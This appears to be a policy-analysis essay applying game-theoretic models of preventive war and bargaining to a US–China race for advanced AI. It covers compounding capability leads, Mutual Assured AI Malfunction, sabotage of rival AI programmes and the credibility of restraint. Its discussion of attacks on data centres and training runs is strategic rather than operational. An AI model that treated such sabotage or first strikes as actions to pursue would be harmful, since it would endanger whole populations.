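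Compounding makes the condition easy to miss at first. In the example with the older model, the leader's chance of winning rises only from 60% to 67% in the first year, too little to cause a war by itself. Over the year that starts in month 11, it rises from 66% to 93%. Suppose it then stays there, and a war would again destroy a tenth of the prize. At month 11, fighting is worth 3.1 to the rival and peace at most 2.5. (If a war would destroy a fifth, the two could still make a deal.)

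Handing over the older model at the start would not solve this. By month 11, the rival would be stronger but still facing a steep decline. The handover would have raised the rival's value of fighting to 3.7, while peace would be worth at most 2.9.

Powell found that the same logic applies to surprise attacks. A state that bargains when it could have struck first gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts the odds much as economic growth would. If a war destroys a tenth of the prize, very patient states will fight when striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. AI that can disable an opponent's networks without warning might create an advantage that large.

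A state may even go to war over a balance of power that it could preserve, if preserving it costs too much. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. A state lagging in AI could face similar costs if it had to protect its nuclear forces against AI that improved every year.

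### Attacks on a leading AI programme

The rival can stop its own decline without conquering the leader. If sabotage halted the leader's progress for six months at the start of the example, the leader's chance of winning at month 23 would be 65% instead of 93%. Receiving the older model would also shorten the rival's lag by six months, but the leader would still have an 88% chance. When growth is this steep, delaying the leader changes the odds far more than helping the rival. A leader that refuses a trade to protect its lead could lose much more of that lead to an attack than to the trade.

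Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this danger into a system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, with methods ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They think great powers are already drifting into this situation, and propose transparency, inspections and a clear escalation ladder to make it more stable.

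Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and gives each a rough probability. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%). If so, it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that this kind of deterrence will slow AI development.

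The speed of takeoff affects the first two premises in opposite ways. If takeoff is very fast, China may notice too late. If it is slow, the United States may never gain an advantage that frightens China enough. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would leave China time to respond. China might also decide that it can keep up by copying, especially if it can still steal model weights late in takeoff, and then it would have no reason to attack. Tight security would protect the American lead but also remove that reassurance. Delaney therefore suggests that anyone who favours this form of deterrence should not want American laboratories to adopt the strongest cybersecurity. Weaker security also lets a rival see what is happening and makes cyberattacks a workable alternative to missiles.

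It is unclear what would trigger an attack. Delaney points out that a leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs in steps too small to provoke a response, a version of Schelling's salami tactics in which the leader takes nothing from anyone. In *Refining MAIM*, MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, also criticises the proposal for relying on unclear red lines that nobody can monitor. MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state.

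In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr goes further and calls the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The threat might also make each side rush to finish before the other could strike. Nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, but this proposal would make striking first a standing policy.

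Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, the threat of sabotage exists even if no one adopts it as a doctrine.

Much of this disagreement is about pace. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so neither side could gain complete dominance at a single moment. Powell's condition supports the view that a gradual shift is safer. If the leader's chance of winning rose from 60% to 93% at an even pace over ten years, the condition would never hold in the example. Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that they disperse and harden data centres to protect their own.

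A rival could also attack because of a mistaken belief. Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI will not end the nuclear powers' ability to destroy one another. In another chapter, Karl Mueller replies in effect that a government might attack anyway if it believed a rival was about to escape retaliation. Mueller lists three ways to discourage such an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish it, and rewarding restraint. The rewards could include agreements to share technology, so an AI concession might prevent an attack.

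### Bargaining over the sources of power

In Powell's model of preventive war, states bargain only over the prize. Chadefaux objects that real states also bargain over weapons, troop positions and other sources of strength. A rising state that gives up some of its future strength now can demand less later, so its promise of restraint is credible without a court to enforce it.

Chadefaux starts with a two-period version of the usual problem, in which a declining state fights because no promise can satisfy it. He then adds military resources to the model, so that each offer covers both territory and resources, and the division of resources determines each side's odds in the next period. He proves that the two states then always reach a peaceful settlement, however large or rapid the shift in power would otherwise have been.

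In the AI example, the leader could make such an offer at month 11. It would let the rival have the whole prize for a year and give it technology that moved it forward by about seven months. If the rival needed that year to turn the technology into military strength, the leader's chance of winning at month 23 would be 85% instead of 93%. If further deals then kept it at 85%, the rival would get 3.1, the same as from fighting, and the leader would get 6.9 instead of the 5.9 it could expect from a war.

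The concession is a large loss for the leader, whose time lead shrinks from twelve months to less than five, but it prevents a war that refusal would cause. It weakens the leader, whose growing strength was the problem, whereas the concessions in Fearon's territorial model strengthen the state that will make the next demand.

The leader could also change the odds by slowing down. In this example, pausing for about five weeks at month 11 would change the odds at month 23 as much as handing the rival seven months of progress, without giving it anything that could later leak to others. However, the leader could reverse a pause at any time, unlike a transfer of knowledge.

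States have made deals of both kinds. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States agreed to limit a navy that was on course to become the world's largest, and the settlement involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the French fleet at two thirds the size of the British one to avoid provoking an attack. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by a treaty of 1951, put French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority, so Germany could keep growing without France having to wonder what it was building. Chadefaux suspects that such bargains are more common than they look, because states often hold back, without any formal talks, from building weapons that would alarm others.

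Chadefaux found several situations in which bargaining over power could still fail:

- **The source of power may be hard to give up.** A state cannot surrender experience or military skill as it can surrender a ship. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because a state can offset such advantages by giving up more material ones. A leader in AI cannot unlearn its methods, but it can use fewer chips.
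- **The same asset may produce both wealth and power.** China might refuse to limit its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. If two states also differ in patience, they may find no division that both accept. Chips raise this problem directly, since the data centre that could design weapons also serves businesses.
- **Other rivals may benefit.** A state that weakens itself to satisfy one opponent has less strength against the rest. Chadefaux showed in a three-state model that war can be the better choice if those other losses are large enough.
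- **Politics at home may get in the way.** Many right-wing politicians in Japan regarded the London Naval Agreement of 1930 as treason, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi, whose government had signed it, was the target of an assassination attempt that year. A later government may also abandon the deal.

Bargaining can also fail, as it did in Fearon's model, when a source of power comes only in large pieces or makes the odds jump.

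### Whether a leader can promise restraint

A leader might prefer to keep its advantage and persuade others that it will not use that advantage to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could make that promise credible and identifies two obstacles. A penalty that would deter the United States today might seem trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Its intentions could also change, because governments change and because great power can alter what the people who hold it want.

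They adapted a standard model of signalling, in which the leader is either restrained or aggressive and the rival cannot tell which. A public promise can deter exploitation because breaking it damages the leader's reputation, but only if that damage is at least as large as an aggressive leader's gain from domination. If the gain is 5 and the damage is 1, an aggressive leader will make the promise, wait until it is strong enough, and break it. By then it may no longer need other countries' goodwill.

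Spending money in advance to prove good intentions works even less well. An aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack, so it would willingly pay the same amount. The rival therefore can't tell from the payment which kind of leader it faces.

Patell and Guest think deposits are more promising. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be very large to outweigh the gains from domination, and a sufficiently powerful leading country might seize it by force.

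Another approach would make domination technically difficult, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Rivals would need proof that every known system refuses, that no secret system exists, and that no system that refuses would help build an obedient successor. Patell and Guest also describe nearer-term steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. None of these steps would be enough alone, and new rules for AI weapons might alarm a rival, who could take them as a sign that such weapons were close.

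Restraint is hardest to demonstrate when the rival is sure that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Doubt about either makes it easier. Suppose a rival will attack if it puts the chance of its own destruction above 10%. It sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the leader would obtain one if so, and a 50% chance that the leader would then use it to destroy the rival. The rival therefore puts the chance of its destruction at 12.5%, and it attacks. If the leader's assurances lower the last probability to just under 40%, the rival doesn't attack. But if the rival is certain that the leader will gain the advantage, the assurances have to lower that probability to below 10%.

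A leader may not have to reassure its rivals forever. A rival that expects to catch up in two years only needs to believe in the leader's restraint until then. Delaney is more doubtful, finding it hard to imagine what the United States could do beforehand to bind itself once the usual international pressures had stopped working. Patell and Guest agree about the hardest case, but expect real governments to be much less certain about both the technology and American intentions.

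### Fast progress that is hard to see

In the example where the leader concedes nothing, its chance of winning takes 20 months to rise from 60% to 80%, then only three more to reach 93%. If the two governments start talks only once the change is obvious, they will have just those three months to negotiate, ratify and carry out a settlement. The negotiators in Washington in 1922 had more time, because navies take years to build. Deterrence would also be rushed, because a rival would have little time to try minor sabotage and wait for a response before deciding on a more serious attack.

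AI is also harder to measure than battleships were. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore disagree about who is ahead, and even go to war with both expecting to win. The paper adds that fear of a disarming attack, even if unfounded, could make states quick to strike in a crisis.

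Satellites can detect a new data centre, but not an algorithm that makes its computers twice as efficient. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this form of deterrence depends on watching a rival's progress, which is harder than its supporters acknowledge. The problem also weakens bargains over chips. A leader that gave up half its chips could run as many AI workers as before once its software doubled in efficiency, and its rival might not notice.

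In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look so similar. Inspectors would have to examine military and economic secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree on features, such as distinct hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. That might help with weapons, but it would not reveal how fast a laboratory's research was improving.

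Experts also disagree about whether moving faster would reduce the danger. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty before very capable AI arrives, so a quicker and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety. In Powell's model, war is more likely when the same shift in power happens faster, so greater openness would have to reduce the risk by more than the speed increases it.

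Openness also has a drawback for the leader. To prove that it is keeping its promises, it may have to show inspectors how its systems work and how quickly they are improving. Anthropic kept such information out of METR's published assessment because it could have helped competitors. Proving its restraint could therefore require the leader to give away some of the research methods it was trying to protect.

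## The argument that any concession costs everything, premise by premise

A government that expects AI to improve itself rapidly might decide never to concede any frontier AI, no matter how small the concession or what a rival offers or threatens. Published work already contains parts of the reasoning for such a rule. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead could compound into a much larger one. Ord warns that research feedback would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all contest more likely. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's commitment problem to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

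The argument below joins such claims into a complete case for refusal. It is a reconstruction, not a summary of any one writer's position.

1. AI research feedback is above its threshold, so a gain in capability grows instead of fading.
2. Whatever the leader hands over strengthens the rival's own research feedback.
3. The rival's gain eventually becomes a decisive lead.
4. The leader cannot divide the concession into steps small enough to be safe.
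5. Nothing the rival could give in return would make up for the loss.
6. The leader stays safe if it refuses.

A government could have good reason to refuse a particular concession even if some of these premises are false, but a rule against every concession is justified only if all six are true.

### How well each premise holds

Present evidence doesn't settle whether feedback is above or below its threshold. Tadepalli's central estimate is barely above it, with a wide range in both directions. Even feedback above the threshold might amplify a small gain only modestly. An arbitrarily small gain would become overwhelming by a fixed date only if growth had a vertical asymptote, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink enough to produce one.

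A transfer strengthens the rival's feedback only if it changes how the rival does research. Better methods and more chips can do that, while a finished model mostly saves the rival time. Even with a complete copy, an equally equipped rival can at best draw level with the leader.

The step from a research lead to decisive power is especially doubtful between nuclear states. In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points to North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to stop its weapons programme despite an enormous advantage. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength matter most, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher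 risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the stakes.

To escape this situation, a state would need a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and it could not test either under real conditions. If a strike depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would work only 37% of the time. Fearon adds that no AI could foresee which route a general would choose by tossing a coin, and that a state facing excellent missile defences could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory.

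Fearon therefore doubts that reaching advanced AI first would bring a "discontinuous leap in classical military advantage". AI might still help a state take less vital territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Pimpale's forecast of cheap interceptors and trackable submarines seriously challenges this view. But the forecast describes a large and lasting lead, and few single concessions would create one.

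In a negotiated deal, the leader can often concede capability in small steps. A tenth of a weights file is useless, but a government can offer an older or smaller model, sell metered access without giving up the weights, or release chips in monthly batches. A thief takes the whole file, so a government deciding whether to tolerate theft has more reason to worry about conceding a lot at once than one deciding whether to sell chips.

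The leader's chances of being compensated depend on how the concession changes the balance of power. Powell shows that if a concession leaves the balance unchanged and both sides know each other's strength, a state always prefers conceding enough to satisfy a rival over fighting it, however much the rival demands for peace. Suppose the rival would win with probability 0.8 and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The state has to offer 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the prize to match what the rival would expect from war, and it keeps 36%. If it fought, it would expect only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%.

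An AI concession does change the balance of power, so the leader may want some other source of strength in return. Chadefaux cites the Cuban missile crisis as an example of such bargaining. The Soviet Union's bargaining power would have risen sharply once its missiles in Cuba were operational, and it and the United States avoided direct conflict by negotiating over the missiles themselves. By analogy, a state that gave up an AI model might ask for limits on its rival's weapons or computing power.

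The compensation the leader needs could also be quite small. In the earlier example, handing over the older model lowered the leader's eventual chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Suppose the whole prize is worth 10, where 1 is the value of enjoying everything in dispute for a year. If the leader's payoff is proportional to its chance of winning, it loses about 0.5, which half a year's enjoyment of everything in dispute would offset.

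Conceding nothing is also risky, because the leader may still pull ahead and give its rival a reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But they expect policymakers without experience of such AI to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely.

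Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. If so, a leader that refuses to share could become the attacker when a rival starts to catch up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller suggests, as Delaney does, that China might prefer copying American AI to attacking it. Mueller adds that China might expect to put the technology to better use.

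Even a low risk of attack can outweigh the benefit of refusing. Suppose the leader could prevent an attack with a concession that sets it back as much as conceding the older model, and each side's long-run share of the prize matches its chance of winning. If the leader refuses and there is peace, it gets 9.3, compared with 8.8 from conceding. If it refuses and the rival attacks today, it gets 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. Ignoring the two years in between, refusing is better only if the chance of an attack is below about 12%.

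### A total loss is still finite

Even if the premises about the loss are all true and the leader would lose everything by conceding, that loss has an upper limit in Fearon's 1996 model. With the whole prize worth 10 at δ = 0.9, a leader that could otherwise keep 60% of it can lose at most 6 by conceding. Fighting and losing is slightly worse than surrendering everything, because the war itself reduces the loser's payoff from 0 to −1.

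A finite loss can still justify a war. If conceding let the leader keep its 60% for one more year and then left it with nothing, it would be worth 0.6, and fighting would be worth more whenever the leader's chance of winning was above 16%. But because the loss is finite, its probability matters. A 1% chance of losing 6 lowers the leader's expected payoff by 0.06, and a good enough offer could make up for that.

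As governments become more patient, the stake and the possible gains from a deal both grow without limit and in the same proportion. The stake is worth 100 at δ = 0.99 and 1,000 at δ = 0.999. This growth may be one source of the idea that the possible loss from conceding AI has no limit, since a government that cares about the next few centuries has much more to lose than one that cares about the next election. But a permanent loss of 5% of the prize is 5% of the stake at any level of patience. Patience changes only the cost of war relative to the stake, and only if that cost is a fixed amount, as in Fearon's model.

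### Small transfers and lumps

On any date before the receiver reaches a vertical asymptote, its capability varies continuously with the size of the transfer. Suppose a rival starts with a capability of 1, has a growth exponent of 2, and would reach its asymptote after 24 months without a transfer. Its capability at month 23 would then be 24. The table shows how much transfers of different sizes today would add by month 23.

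| Gain in capability today | Capability at month 23 | Gain by month 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 24.06 | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 24.6 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 31.5 | 31% |
| 10% | Past the asymptote since month 21.8 | Without limit |

The growth is very steep, but the leader can make the effect at month 23 as small as it likes by choosing a small enough transfer. If the odds of winning a war vary smoothly with capability, they also vary smoothly with the transfer. Fearon's result for land then suggests that the leader will lose ground gradually, through a series of demands that it would rather meet than fight over.

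Extending this result from land to AI is an inference. It also requires that the two states be similarly patient, as Chadefaux showed, and that the balance of power not shift so quickly by itself that one of them attacks anyway.

Steep growth limits how large a "small" transfer can be. Suppose the two sides would otherwise be level at month 23, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. A 1% gain today then shifts the odds by nearly 7 percentage points. In the earlier example of a jump, a shift of just under 3 points was enough to make a state fight. To stay below that figure here, the leader would have to keep the gain to about 0.4%. (The comparison is rough, because the earlier threshold was for a shift that comes within a year.)

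A government might limit a rival's gain to 0.4% by adjusting the number of chips it sells. It would have much less control over the effect of a complete AI model, which might make the rival 10% more capable or add nothing. The theoretical model therefore predicts that a leader will lose ground gradually if it can control the size of its concessions. If it cannot, it will probably refuse to make them, and the rival will go to war if it would rather fight than accept the present division.

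### When the first to finish takes everything

Now suppose that the first side to reach a vertical asymptote takes the whole prize unopposed. Before then, a slightly larger head start slightly improves a side's odds of winning. This relationship gets steeper as the leader approaches its asymptote, and at the asymptote it becomes a step at equal capability. The rival's chance of winning is then 0 if it is behind and 1 if it is ahead, and the outcome is random if the two are exactly level. Fearon's river example has the same kind of step, but at the riverbank instead of at equal capability.

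A concession then hurts the leader only if it changes who finishes first. In the example with the older model, the leader still finishes six months ahead of the rival, so it loses nothing. Handing over its best current model would leave the two level and turn a certain win into an even chance, so the leader would lose half the stake on average. If the rival also had more computing power, the same model would let it overtake the leader, which would then lose the whole stake.

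This inference from Fearon's model contradicts the claim that any concession loses the leader everything. Under the most extreme assumption about takeoff, the leader loses nothing from many concessions, including providing any AI model that still leaves the rival behind. But these concessions can add up. If the rival is a year behind and each concession saves it three months, the leader loses nothing from the first three but half the stake from the fourth, which closes the gap.

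The same step makes refusal more dangerous. A rival that is certain to finish second expects to lose everything. In the last year before takeoff, the most it can get from peace is that year's whole prize, worth 1. If it still has a 40% chance of winning a war, fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, so it attacks. A concession that leaves the rival behind would not prevent the attack, because the rival would still lose everything the following year.

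Bringing the rival exactly level could prevent this war. Suppose the leader keeps 60% of the prize for the last year and the rival gets 40%. After that, each has an even chance of taking everything. That chance is worth 5 next year, or 4.5 discounted to today. The deal is worth 5.1 to the leader, who would get 5 from fighting, and 4.9 to the rival, who would get 3. Both prefer the deal, although the leader gives up a certain victory. In practice it would be fragile, since neither side could be sure the other had no hidden advantage.

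A leader could instead promise restraint. Patell and Guest consider the objection that this would itself be an undue concession, and reply that it would serve American interests, because a preventive war would do the United States great harm even if the country would probably win. The United States would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They note that at times during the Cold War it arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

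### Not knowing where the step is

No government knows whether AI progress will produce a decisive step, or how large a lead would be needed to cross it. Suppose a leader believes that the step exists and is equally likely to be anywhere between a 40% and a 60% share of capability for the rival. A rival with 45% then has an expected 25% chance of winning, and a rival with 46% has a 30% chance. The rival's expected odds rise steeply with its share, but they don't jump at any point. A small enough transfer therefore shifts them only slightly, so uncertainty weakens the case for refusing every concession.

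A large transfer can still be too risky. Suppose the rival holds 25% of what is in dispute and has a 40% chance of winning a war. It demands a complete model, which has a 90% chance of making no difference and a 10% chance of raising its chance of winning to 90%. On average, the transfer raises the rival's chance of winning by 10% × 50 = 5 percentage points. That chance currently exceeds the rival's share by 15 points, as in the earlier example of a jump, so the threshold for war is again just under 3 points, and the average shift is above it.

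Comparing the payoffs confirms this. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the leader. If it concedes, it keeps three quarters of the prize for a year, worth 0.75. The following year, its position is worth 5 if the transfer made no difference and nothing if the transfer shifted the odds. With a 10% chance of a shift, this averages 4.5, or 4.05 discounted to today. Conceding is therefore worth 4.8 in total, so the leader fights. With a 5% chance, conceding would be worth slightly more than 5 and the leader would give up the model. The leader fights if the chance is above about 5.6%.

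Nobody can estimate such a probability that precisely. Of two well-informed governments, one could easily put the risk at 2% and the other at 10%. If the rival has the lower estimate, it may demand a model, believing that the leader will agree, and end up at war.

A rival can also divide a risky demand into parts. A transfer with a 1% chance of the same shift moves the odds by only half a percentage point on average, so the leader would accept it. Ten such transfers, if their risks are independent, have almost a 10% chance of causing at least one shift. The leader would have fought over a single transfer with that much risk.

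Governments sometimes make concessions partly to find out what a rival wants. Powell describes how Britain and France were unsure of Hitler's ambitions in the 1930s and made ever larger concessions to try to satisfy him. As Britain learned more, it became less willing to concede. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

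An AI leader could similarly begin with a small transfer and watch how much it speeds up the rival's research. But if growth is faster than exponential, the effect may become clear too late. In the example with an asymptote after 24 months, a 1% gain today grows to only 2% by month 12, which would be hard to detect, but reaches 31% by month 23. Ord suggests getting more direct evidence by requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times. A government could then see whether these were falling towards zero, as an asymptote would require.

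### Four takeoff assumptions

A single takeoff could include several kinds of growth. On the path Ord finds plausible, growth speeds up as automation shortens each generation, then settles into a fast exponential, then levels off near a ceiling. A percentage gain from a transfer at the start of this path would grow during the first stage, hold steady during the second and fade during the third.

The table treats four assumptions separately, and in each row a transfer makes the rival 10% more capable today. The second column shows the effect by the time the rival's capability would otherwise have grown about a hundredfold. The shifts in odds assume that the two sides would otherwise be level by then, and that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined capability. The growth figures use Ord's equations. The last two columns are inferences from Fearon's model, which was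 not about AI.

| Takeoff assumption | Effect of a 10% transfer | Continuity of p(x) | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading (m = 0.5) | Shrinks to 1%, shifting the odds by 0.2 points | Continuous and shallow | Peace, with concessions available at a modest price |
| Proportional (m = 1) | Stays at 10%, shifting the odds by 2.4 points | Continuous | Gradual loss without war, if transfers are no larger than this |
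| Faster than exponential, with six-month generations | Makes the rival 3.4 times as capable, shifting the odds by 27 points | Continuous on every date, but increasingly steep | Gradual loss if transfers are very small; refusal of a 10% transfer, and war if the rival is dissatisfied |
| Vertical asymptote (m = 2) | Grows without limit, with the rival reaching its asymptote after 21.8 months instead of 24 | Step at equality | No loss if the rival still finishes second, and loss of the whole stake if it overtakes; a rival certain to finish second may attack anyway |
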